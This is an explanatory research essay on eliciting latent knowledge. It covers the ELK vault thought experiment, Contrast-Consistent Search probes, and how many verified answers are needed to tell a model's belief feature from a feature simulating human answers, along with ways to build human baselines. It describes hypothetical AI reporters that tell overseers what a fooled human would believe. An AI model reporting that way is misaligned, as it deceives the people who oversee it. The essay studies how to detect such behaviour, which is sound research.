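# Finding verifiable questions that a model can answer but humans cannot

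## Why a few verified answers are needed to find what a model believes

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. These encode the information the model has computed about the text so far, including its language, tone, subject and, it seems, something about whether a statement is true.

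A model's output can differ from what the model has worked out internally. It may repeat a common misconception because people usually do in the text it learned from, or, if it learned from human ratings, it may produce whatever the raters find convincing. Latent knowledge is information a model holds internally, whether or not it appears in the output. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

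The usual tool for finding what a model believes is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations, which amounts to measuring how far the activations lie along one direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that most studies agree truthfulness probably has a linear representation. But a probe normally learns from examples labelled by people, and people can't label examples when they don't know the answers.

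### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. The system relies on a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The owners want to ask questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", so they add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers. They train the reporter on cases so simple that they are sure of the answers.

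Two different reporters would pass that training. An honest one, which the three researchers call the direct translator, puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is it still there?" | Human simulator: "Is it still there?" |
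|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the camera image | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

The predictor must have represented the fake internally, or it could not have predicted the footage. The simulator still answers "yes" because the footage is the same whether the diamond is safe or gone, as the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out. Adding more easy cases doesn't help, since both reporters get all of them right. If the owners ever mislabel a case, the simulator gives the same wrong answer and scores better than the honest reporter.

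A helpful case is one where the people watching can't tell what happened but someone knows by other means. Christiano and colleagues considered a case in which a trusted operator tampers with the vault, tries to fool the watchers, and then supplies the labels. These labels rule out a simulation of the watchers, but not a simulation of a more thorough person who checks for every trick a human could have thought of, since that would include the operator's trick. The researchers then considered stronger versions, in which AI assistants extend what the operator understands, and concluded that better data alone does not solve the problem in the worst case. They reject a method if it has even one conceivable failure, but the point also applies under less strict standards, because "humans don't know" always means that some particular humans don't know, given the time and tools they have.

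### How CCS searches without labels

A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more empirical method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Without using labels, CCS searches a real model's activations for a direction that has one of the logical properties of truth.

The method starts from a set of yes/no questions without answers. It turns each question into a contrast pair, with one text that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "No" (x⁻). For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a pair. One of the two texts is true, but the method doesn't require anyone to label which.

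The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). These differ in two respects: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the truth difference is interesting, so a normalisation step tries to remove the other. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No":

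φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the direction, b is an offset and σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into that range. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two losses small, on average over all pairs:

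consistency loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is lowest when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Together, the two losses are 0 + 0.01 for a pair at 0.9 and 0.1, 0 + 0.25 for a pair at 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.64 + 0.81 for a pair at 0.9 and 0.9. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) found that the confidence loss also pulls θ towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, which helps when truth is such a direction and misleads when it isn't.

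To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and compares the result with 0.5. The losses don't determine whether a result above 0.5 means "yes". Reversing the signs of θ and b changes every output p to 1 − p. The pair at 0.9 and 0.1 becomes a pair at 0.1 and 0.9, and its loss is still 0.01. Because the reversal leaves the loss of any exactly consistent probe unchanged, CCS needs other information to determine whether high or low outputs mean "true".

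In their tests, Burns and colleagues treated whichever end gave better accuracy as "true", which uses one bit of label information. They also described a way to choose the end without labels. If two statements A and B land at opposite ends, one of them is false, so "A and B" is also false, and the end where it lands is the "false" end. This requires a model that can evaluate conjunctions. It also identifies only which end means "false", not whether the ends track truth or human opinion, because a coherent set of human opinions follows the same rule for "and" as the truth does.

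CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own recalibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The datasets covered material that people can judge, such as film reviews, news topics and simple inferences. What a model believes about such material is nearly the same as what it expects a person to say, so a good score can't show which of the two CCS detected.

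*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach the best possible CCS loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. In its experiments, CCS often found the most prominent feature instead of knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, newer label-free methods and methods that learn from easy labelled questions. None worked reliably when another feature was more salient than truth, when the training set was imbalanced or when questions were beyond the model's ability.

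### Burns's argument that only a few bits remain

So CCS can at best produce candidates. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, took roughly that view in December 2022, when he described how the method might extend to models that know more than people do. A truth-like feature is a direction in activation space that behaves consistently like truth, for example by giving opposite values to a statement and its negation. Burns expected a model that knows more than people to have at least two such features, a belief feature that represents what the model takes to be true and a human-answer feature that represents what the model expects a human to say.

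He also expected few others, because a model computes what helps it predict text. Whether a claim is true often helps, and so does whether people would believe it. Whether Bill Gates would believe it hardly ever helps, unless the prompt mentions him.

Next, Burns supposed that a search could find all the truth-like features. It would run a method like CCS, keep the direction that method returns, then look for another low-loss direction uncorrelated with the first, and repeat. The truth-like features left at the end are the candidates. But on everyday questions, the belief feature and the human-answer feature are strongly correlated, because people are mostly right about such questions. The search probably needs hard questions among its inputs to distinguish the two, though it doesn't need their answers.

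The most contestable assumption is that one of the candidates is the belief feature. Burns argued for it with a thought experiment in which a model gets a prompt full of very hard questions, each with its correct answer, all of which the model knows and no human does. A good predictor of text should continue with correct answers, and to do that it has to represent which answers are correct. Burns estimated a 75–80% chance that models will represent truth in this way, including cases where this takes an easy change to the prompt or the training. One early commenter agreed that this was more likely than not but thought the argument left out the hard part, which is how simple that representation is to read. If a model understands things that people don't, it is not obvious why claims about those things should lie along a straight line.

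If all of this holds, picking one of the K remaining candidates takes only log₂ K bits of information, so two candidates take one bit, eight take three, and 1,024 take ten. An unknown sign adds one more bit. Burns imagined needing one to three bits and thought that even ten would make little difference.

He hoped to supply those bits without labels, for instance by checking which candidate stays confident where humans have no idea. The more direct way is to use trusted labels, which are answers that someone has checked rather than just judged plausible. A dozen trusted labels may be plenty for choosing among eight finished candidates. They would be too few to train a probe from scratch, because a linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers, and a dozen labels would leave almost all of them undetermined.

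Recent work still needs labels of some kind. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), whose main experiments use a game about one secret bit, proposes a remedy that relies on labelled examples of deception. It does not show how to identify a truth probe without them.

Burns mentioned another candidate, "what a misaligned AI system would say". A simulated misaligned system may have as much information as the model itself, so a label that rules out the human-answer feature can fail to rule out this candidate.

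### Whether there could be exponentially many candidates

Much depends on how many candidate features there are. One critic pointed out that language models are good at role-play and might have a truth-like feature for each of hundreds of political or philosophical outlooks. Sorting through that many would be tedious, but identifying the right one among even 500 takes only nine bits of information.

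A commenter on Burns's argument raised a more serious possibility, that the number of truth-like features might grow exponentially with the width of the model. Suppose a model stores three facts, each on its own axis. The statement of the first fact has the activation (1, 0, 0) and its denial has (−1, 0, 0), the second fact uses (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and so on. Any direction whose entries are all 1 or −1, such as (1, −1, 1), gives every statement a value of 1 or −1 and gives its denial the opposite value, which is all the consistency that CCS requires. There are 2³ = 8 such directions, and with d facts on d axes there are 2ᵈ. Choosing among them takes d bits, or one trusted label for each fact, so the labels would already contain every answer the probe could give.

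Farquhar and colleagues proved a similar theorem for probes of any form, but they noted that the probes used in practice might be unable to express most of those solutions. In the one-hot case's activation space, a plain linear probe can express all of them.

The objector did not think real models store facts this way, and expected something in between, with facts in groups, such as things that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, or claims that depend on whether climate change is real. A network could then represent truth by combining the groups with the right signs, but directions for all the wrong combinations would also exist. With a few hundred groups, picking out the right combination would take a few hundred bits of information. The objector thought the approach might still work if that much information were available.

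Another commenter replied that a model cannot hold exponentially many features. Every feature it computes has to come from its parameters, so the number of features can grow at most in proportion to the number of parameters. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the parameter count grows with the square of the width d, times the depth, and the best depth grows roughly with log d. The number of features is therefore at most on the order of d² log d. For a width of 4,096, that is about 200 million, and picking one item out of 200 million takes 28 bits. So even if every feature were truth-like, about thirty labels could carry enough information to pick out the right one, though the exact number depends on a constant that the estimate leaves out.

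The objector answered that the two of them were counting different things. CCS returns directions with a low loss, and a direction can have a low loss even if the model doesn't compute it. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team that proposed extensions to CCS, made the same distinction. Hänni called the candidates in such a search "prefeatures", said that the model uses only some of them as features, and noted that no one yet had a method for listing the ones it does use.

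Newer theory doesn't settle the matter either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites classical results showing that on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough for m features, if only k of them are active at a time and the decoding can be non-linear. For a fixed k, m can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Width alone therefore doesn't impose a low limit on the number of features, so the reply has to depend on its argument about parameters.

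The objection looks right about CCS as published, though the reply also looks right if the search could be limited to features the model uses. Hänni proposed also testing candidates against the logic of "and" and "or", rules of inference and the laws of probability, which would rule out many of the arbitrary sign patterns. But any coherent set of opinions would pass these tests, including a well-informed human's. Because there may be several groups, labelling ten questions from one narrow subject may fix the sign of only one group.

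### The three conditions for a usable question

A trusted label can distinguish the belief feature from the human-answer feature only on a question where the two differ. A usable question is therefore one that the model can answer correctly, that humans cannot, and whose answer someone can check. The overlap is the set of questions that meet all three conditions for a given model, group of humans and method of checking.

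Suppose an old magazine printed two unsigned book reviews, and we ask whether the same person wrote both. The model has inferred from small habits of phrasing that the same person did. Readers who compare the two can only guess, and most of them guess "no" because the reviews disagree about everything. The magazine's unpublished payment book lists a single author for both. The belief feature reads "yes", while the human-answer feature reads "no" or is near the middle. The question is usable because the two features differ and the payment book shows that the belief feature is correct.

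If the reviews carried the author's signature, humans would know the answer. Both features would give "yes", so the label "yes" would fit both. A thousand questions like this would not help us choose between the features. Burns and colleagues tested CCS mostly on questions of this kind.

If the unsigned reviews were each cut to a single bland sentence, they would have no recognisable style, so the model wouldn't know who wrote them either, and the belief feature's output would be close to random. The payment book would contradict it about half the time, and whoever is choosing among the candidates might discard the right one for failing a question the model couldn't answer. The model also has to know the answer as it reads, not just be able to work it out later. Burns and colleagues noted that their method needs a model that can judge the input and actually does so while reading. A model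 that needs several pages of written reasoning to identify the author may have nothing about authorship in the activations that the probe reads.

Finally, suppose we restore the full reviews but burn the payment book. The model can answer the question and the readers can't, so the two features disagree, as they should, but nobody can tell which of them is right. Using a verdict from a panel of literary scholars as the label would tend to favour the wrong candidate, because the human-answer feature predicts human judgements like theirs.

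## Working out how much a verified question tells and how many are needed

Suppose a search has left two candidates, X and Y. One is the belief feature and the other is the human-answer feature, but we don't know which is which. On the questions we plan to use, the belief feature is right with probability a and the human-answer feature with probability h. Assume for now that we know both numbers, that the trusted labels are always correct, and that the two features err independently.

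### The value of one labelled question

Someone checks the answer to a question and compares it with the answers X and Y gave. If both were right, we learn nothing about which one is the belief feature, because that happens with probability a·h either way. We also learn nothing if both were wrong, so only questions on which X and Y disagree help us tell them apart.

If X was right and Y wrong, the probability of that result is a(1 − h) if X is the belief feature and h(1 − a) if Y is. The odds in favour of X therefore go up by a factor of

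a(1 − h) / (h(1 − a))

It is easier to add than to multiply, so we take the logarithm to base 2 and count evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Every disagreement that X wins adds the logarithm of that factor to the case for X, and every one it loses subtracts the same amount. The belief feature should win on a share a(1 − h) of all questions and lose on a share h(1 − a). The difference between the two shares is a − h, so the expected evidence per question is

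(a − h) · log₂[a(1 − h) / (h(1 − a))] bits

Going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits.

| a | h | Bits per question | Questions needed for 6.6 bits | Lead in disagreements won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | about 4 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 | about 23 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0006 | about 11,500 | 115 |
| equal to h | equal to a | 0 | no number is enough | none |

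The row with 0.80 and 0.60 is modelled on a task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), where pretrained models guess a blogger's gender from the text much more accurately than people do. The row with 0.51 shows how quickly the number of questions needed grows when the model's answers are barely better than guesses. For small gaps, the evidence per question is proportional to the square of a − h, so halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. In the last row, X and Y may disagree all the time, but they win equally often.

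The question counts are averages for someone who checks one question at a time and stops when the odds reach 99 to 1. Someone who must fix the number in advance needs more, because a few questions can favour the wrong feature by chance. With a = 0.95 and h = 0.50, labelling exactly four questions and taking the better scorer (with a coin toss for ties) picks the belief feature about 93% of the time. Reaching 99% takes nine questions in this case, about 55 for the next row and about 27,000 for the row after that.

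The candidates' outputs are available before anyone checks an answer, so only the questions on which they disagree need checking. With a = 0.80 and h = 0.60, they disagree on 44% of questions, so only about ten of the 23 need to be checked in the archive.

### Confident mistakes tell more than ignorance

When people have no idea how to answer a yes/no question, the human-answer feature is right about half the time by luck. Half of the questions that the belief feature gets right are then wasted, because both features give the same answer. If people are confidently wrong, h falls below 0.5 and fewer questions are wasted.

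If a belief feature has a = 0.80 and humans can only guess (h = 0.50), each question gives 0.6 bits, so reaching 6.6 bits takes about 11 questions. If humans hold a misconception and h = 0.30, each question gives 1.6 bits and about four are enough. With a = 0.95 and h = 0.20, a question gives 4.7 bits on average, more than twice what it gives at the same a when humans guess.

So a good question set would include popular errors as well as obscure facts. But a question about a misconception can only separate the belief feature from a feature that represents the views of people who hold the misconception. A feature that represents the views of specialists who know better would also match the correct answer.

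### Fixing which end means "true"

All of this assumes that we know which end of each candidate means "true". Finding out takes one more bit per candidate, which we can get from easy questions that people can answer. A reversed feature is wrong wherever the original is right, so if a feature is 95% accurate on easy questions, its reversal is 5% accurate. One label therefore gives 3.8 bits of evidence about which of the two we have. Labels on two easy questions are usually enough, and the same two questions work for every candidate that is accurate on easy questions.

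Putting the easy questions first matters. If h = 0.20 on the hard questions and someone picked each candidate's end by its score on those same questions, they would reverse the human-answer feature and give it a score of 80%.

Farquhar and colleagues had to avoid this trap in one experiment. Their prompt described a character, Alice, who names a text's topic correctly unless it is a company, in which case she answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. They used only texts about other topics to decide which end of each probe meant which answer. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's wrong answers for companies. If the researchers had also used the company texts to choose the ends, some of those probes could have been reversed, and the effect would have been harder to see.

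### More than two candidates

A yes/no label can at best halve the number of candidates still in play, so 1,024 candidates need at least ten labels, in line with Burns's count. (A label can still be worth 1.9 bits in the table above, because those bits measure how far the odds between two candidates move, and one label can more than double them.)

Ten questions are too few in practice because a wrong candidate can get them all right by chance. If each of the 1,023 wrong candidates has an independent 50% chance of being right on each question, on average one of them gets all ten right. With twenty questions, the average number of wrong candidates that get at least 19 right is only 0.02. The number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so even a very long list of candidates is practical.

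Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proved a bound of this form for a closely related problem. They train a classifier with several outputs, called heads, that all fit the same training examples but disagree on new ones. If every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, one head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The label of a single photo of a cow in the desert shows which head to keep. For k heads, they show that it is enough to label

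m = 2(ln 2k − ln δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen examples, where Δ is the gap in accuracy between the best head and the runner-up, and δ is the chance of a wrong choice that we are willing to accept. With Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 60 labels for two candidates, 73 for eight and 121 for 1,024. These are larger than the numbers above because the bound covers the worst case and assumes nothing about how the candidates' errors are related.

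The number of verified questions needed here depends much more on Δ than on k. Hundreds of features for political or philosophical outlooks would add little to that number if they had no bearing on the questions. But a single feature for a famous expert on the subject could be a close runner-up, and many more questions would then be needed.

Lee and colleagues needed fewer labels when they chose the examples on which the heads disagreed most. On images that combined a handwritten digit with a photo of a vehicle, one label was enough to pick the better of two heads, while with randomly chosen examples, it took up to 32.

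Work on choosing among pretrained classifiers supports the same conclusion. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for choosing which examples to label on more than 1,500 classifiers. It reduced the number of labels needed to find the best one by up to 94% compared with the strongest alternative. The method in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) often needs fewer than 25 labels, where earlier methods often needed hundreds or thousands. But it uses agreement among the classifiers to decide what to label, which seems risky here because several candidates might follow different groups of people who share a mistake. The belief feature would then be in the minority when it is right and they are wrong.

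All these methods pick a winner even when the right candidate is missing. Canavan and colleagues used statements from a fact-checking website to test label-free methods and methods trained on easy labelled questions. Although the prompt asked whether each statement was correct, every method except one kind of ensemble gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. Using labels to choose among such candidates would only find the least bad one. The winner's accuracy therefore matters as well as its lead. If a model's own answers are right 80% of the time and the winning candidate scores 60%, the belief feature probably wasn't among the candidates.

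### Correlated errors and wrong labels

The two features come from the same network, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Let u be the share of questions that only the belief feature gets right, and v the share that only the human-answer feature gets right. Then u − v is still a − h, and the expected evidence becomes

(a − h) · log₂(u / v) bits

With a = 0.80 and h = 0.60, independent errors give u = 0.32 and v = 0.12. If both features tend to fail on the same questions, the values might be u = 0.24 and v = 0.04. The candidates then disagree less often, but the disagreements are more one-sided, so the number of questions needed drops from 23 to about 13. If the features tend to fail on different questions, with u = 0.38 and v = 0.18, the number rises to about 31. This kind of correlation is therefore mostly harmless, and the more likely case, failing on the same questions, reduces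 the number needed.

Correlation between questions is a bigger problem. If a feature that is right about one question in a subject tends to be right about the rest, forty questions from four subjects provide less evidence than forty independent questions. With ten questions per subject and a correlation of 0.5 within each subject, the usual correction divides the count by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about seven independent questions. Ten questions from ten different subjects would therefore provide more evidence than these forty.

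Labels can also be wrong. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the case with a = 0.95 and h = 0.50 needs about seven questions instead of four, which is tolerable. Errors that lean towards what people believe are much worse. They can arise, for example, when whoever compiled the record wrote down the common opinion without checking. With a = 0.80 and h = 0.60, the evidence falls to zero once 31% of the labels are wrong in this way on the questions that only the belief feature gets right. Beyond that, the labels favour the human-answer feature. Random errors would have to reach 50% to reduce the evidence to zero. A small set of labels from a source that can't share the human mistake is probably more useful than a large set of plausible labels.

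### When a and h are unknown

In practice nobody knows a and h exactly. The simplest test that doesn't require them is a sign test, which ignores the questions on which two candidates agree and counts who wins the rest. If the candidates were equally accurate, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss. In ten disagreements, either candidate would win by 9 to 1 or better about 2% of the time, and by 8 to 2 or better about 11% of the time. Eight is the smallest number of disagreements for which the chance of either candidate winning them all is below 1%.

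A lead of two was enough when we knew that a = 0.95 and h = 0.50, but we need more questions when we don't know the accuracies. A middle way is to assume only that the belief feature wins more than half of the disagreements, and to treat every win rate between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After n straight wins, the odds are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 to 1, so six wins give 127 to 1.

Both methods assume that the more accurate candidate is the belief feature, and neither tests this. The choice of questions has to justify the assumption. On questions that people answer better than the model does, the same calculation would strongly favor the human-answer feature.

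### A test that needs no labels

Burns's idea of choosing the feature by its confidence needs no labels. On questions that only the model can answer, the human-answer feature should be near 50/50, meaning "I don't know", while the belief feature should be confidently "true" or "false". We would keep the confident one. This would work in the example of the two book reviews even though the payment book was burnt, because nobody would have to know the answers.

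One commenter objected that simulated humans can be confident and wrong, especially when people think they have all the relevant information but are being deceived or have missed something subtle. Both features would then be confident, so confidence couldn't separate them. Burns agreed that there are plenty of such cases but replied that we can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work. The two approaches therefore need different questions, since the popular misconceptions that work best for labels work worst for the confidence test.

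If the model doesn't know the answer either, as with the factors of a sufficiently large number, a well-behaved belief feature would also sit near 50/50 and the test would give no result. Existing probes don't behave this well. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school maths problems with typical liberal or conservative value statements, which have no factual answer. They wanted extreme scores on the maths and middling scores on the politics. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, but with every label-free or easy-to-hard method, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the spread in scores, where 50% would mean that the probe was equally confident about both. They acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, but the result counts against a test that treats confidence as a sign of knowledge.

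The confidence loss of CCS may be part of the problem. If the hard questions are in the training set, that loss pushes the human-answer feature away from 0.5, the value the test checks for. Farquhar and colleagues mention the opposite failure, in which a modified version of CCS became more accurate even though its outputs clustered around 0.5. An output of 0.9 from such a probe may not mean 90% confidence in any useful sense.

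In *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models"*, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues suggested replacing the confidence loss with more of the laws of probability. For any two statements P and Q, exactly one of "P and Q", "P and not Q", "not P and Q" and "not P and not Q" is true, so the four probabilities should add up to one. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything gets a total of two and fails. A probe can express real uncertainty about P and still pass, as the confidence test requires. One commenter worried that the open models of the time handled "and" and "or" too poorly for this to work.

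### Preferring the more consistent candidate

Another proposal from the discussion of Burns's argument also needs no labels, and ranks the candidates by how well they follow rules of inference. If a candidate marks "P" and "P implies Q" as true, it should also mark "Q" as true, and we count how often it doesn't. The commenter who suggested this assumed that more intelligent reasoners are more consistent, so if a model knows more than people do, its belief feature should fail less often than its human-answer feature.

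This might work even against a simulated AI system as well informed as the model, where labels can't help because a = h. The commenter thought a model would presumably spend less computation on removing contradictions from an imagined point of view than from its own picture of the world. Similarly, people find it easier to tell the truth consistently than to keep up an equally complicated lie.

Farquhar and colleagues object that a simulated agent's beliefs can also be consistent. But a ranking, unlike a pass-or-fail test, works even if the belief feature is only somewhat more consistent than its rivals. The assumption that it is more consistent is still a guess. A model could represent a careful logician's opinions more coherently than its own, and another commenter pointed to research on human-like errors in language models' reasoning.

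A candidate could also look inconsistent only because the model read a sentence differently than we meant it. Hänni notes that ordinary language hardly distinguishes "P implies Q" from "P and Q" or from "Q, supposing that P". Hänni's remedy is to use a restricted set of sentences that are hard to misread, such as claims that the height of a famous building lies between two values, joined by "and" and "or". The team had not yet run these tests when Hänni described them.

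## Checking that humans cannot answer the question

Whoever builds a question set has to state which humans cannot answer the questions, how long those people have and what they may use. With the two unsigned book reviews described earlier, an ordinary reader can only guess whether one person wrote both. A scholar who has studied the magazine for years may recognise the writer. A scholar with a week and a computer can also compare how often each review uses common words such as "of" and "but". So "humans cannot answer this" is true of the ordinary reader, doubtful for the first scholar and perhaps false for the second.

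### Which human the model simulates

The choice between candidates depends on h, the accuracy of the human-answer feature. The relevant human is therefore the one the model simulates, who may be much better informed than a paid annotator. Most text about enzymes, for example, comes from biochemists. Suppose annotators score 50% on a set of enzyme questions, the simulated biochemist scores 90% and the belief feature scores 95%. Someone who plans with h = 0.50 would expect to need about four questions but would actually need about 120.

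It is hard to tell which human a model simulates, and this may change with the prompt. A question formatted like a post on a beginners' forum may lead the model to predict a beginner's answer. Representing what raters believe also helps a model trained on human ratings to get higher ratings, and paid annotators are the right group to test for that feature. The safest reference human is probably the best-informed author in the training data, because if this person cannot answer a question, the others usually cannot either.

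That standard rules out most exams and benchmarks. If specialists wrote the answer key from their own knowledge, at least one human could answer the questions. No question with a checkable answer can exclude the possibility that the model is simulating a human who has run the check and looked in the payment book.

### Running the human baseline

A human baseline is the measured accuracy of a stated group of people, with stated time and tools, on the same questions the model gets. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools, which is good advice here too. But the group it proposes, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, would be too easy for a model to beat.

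*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, comes closer to what is needed. Its organisers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Taking the best attempt makes sense when a question should be rejected if even one informed person can answer it. It doesn't work for single yes/no questions, though, because if two people guess, at least one will be right 75% of the time. For those, it is better to look for a specialist who is right across many questions or can explain the answer.

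*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) provides a useful template for testing a larger group. The researchers recruited 424 fact checkers online, paid them £15 an hour and encouraged them to spend at most ten minutes on each question. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and the researchers excluded four people who failed attention checks. Participants could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. For our purpose, we would have to forbid AI tools, or the baseline would partly measure what a model knows. A bonus for correct answers would also give people more reason to persist than hourly pay does.

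Borrowing a human baseline from an earlier study is cheaper than collecting a new one, but the baseline can mislead if the tasks differ. *CogArena* (2026), which compares AI agents with people on psychology experiments, takes most of its human figures from published work. Its organisers acknowledge that their version of one visual task is probably easier than the original, so people would likely score higher on it than the published figure. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks evaluators to state such differences, along with the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had.

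If a group gets 60 of 100 questions right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.10

so the group's accuracy on questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Extra people are a poor substitute for extra questions, since people tend to find the same ones hard. But a very small group, such as the five annotators behind the human figure for the blogger-gender task, leaves open how another five would have done.

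The average person's accuracy can be a badly misleading estimate of h. Suppose 60% of people answer each of 100 yes/no questions correctly. The average person scores 60%, but the majority is right every time, and so is a human-answer feature that gives the most common answer. Noticing this takes many answers per question, because the majority in a sample of three people would be right on only about 65% of the questions, and in a sample of 25 on about 85%. It is therefore worth collecting more than a handful of answers per question and reporting the majority's accuracy as well as individuals' accuracy.

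The answers should also show whether people don't know the answer or share a misconception, since questions of the first kind suit the confidence test and questions of the second kind suit trusted labels. If people don't know, their answers split roughly evenly and their confidence is low. If they share a misconception, most of them confidently give the same wrong answer. When 20 people guess, 15 or more of them choose the wrong answer on about 2% of questions, so any apparent misconception should be checked with a second group. A badly worded question can also produce an even split, so participants need a way to report ambiguity.

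### People and models on the same questions

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether people and AI make different enough mistakes for a combination to beat either alone. They put together 1,886 questions from nine datasets, collected three to five human answers to each, and took the most common of 20 answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They left out one dataset on which the model was almost always right. The results for the 952 test questions from the other eight include the following:

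| Questions | Human majority | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Fact-finding (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Spotting an AI tutor's hidden aim (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| All eight datasets | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The best combination reached 69.3%, barely more than the model alone. One reason is that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Since the model's accuracy was 19 points higher than people's, it must have been right and people wrong on about 28%. If the two candidate features behaved like this, about 21 questions would be enough to choose between them.

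But most of that 28% is probably unusable. The participants were laypeople, and Xu and colleagues note that experts might do very differently on the science questions. Many of the questions that only the model got right needed a detail from a long text, an obscure fact or more calculation than people can do in their heads. Someone with a day and a computer could answer many of these.

On Hidden Agenda, people detected manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats such as disguised links. The human majority was slightly more accurate overall, so labels from this dataset would, if anything, favour the human-answer feature.

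*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a much larger human sample. It used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each of which more than 300 medical students had answered. On 70.4% of the third that students found hardest, over 90% of the 21 models tested were right. But the examiners know the answers to these questions.

Questions that most people get wrong need an extra check, because models can make the same mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared open models with students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When a model chose a wrong option, it chose the one most popular with students about half the time or slightly more, compared with a third by chance. The belief feature may therefore also be wrong on a question that most people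 get wrong.

### Asking the model what humans would answer

Because h describes something inside the model, we can estimate it more directly than with a human baseline by asking the model what the stated humans would answer. For example, we might ask in a fresh conversation, without revealing the answer, how many of 100 biochemists with an hour and no computer would say "yes". The share of questions on which the predicted majority is right is an estimate of h.

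We then compare the model's predictions with the answers we collected from people. The most useful questions for this comparison are those that the model answers correctly and most people answered wrongly. If the model predicts that people would answer these correctly too, its own knowledge has probably biased its predictions.

Several studies suggest that this happens often. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, showed 35 models 4,407 everyday statements and asked whether they agreed with each one and whether most people would. They asked 2,046 people the same two questions about 50 statements each. Most models almost always gave the same answer to both questions. This is partly reasonable, because a model that shares the common view should expect most people to agree with it, but it doesn't reassure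 us about harder questions.

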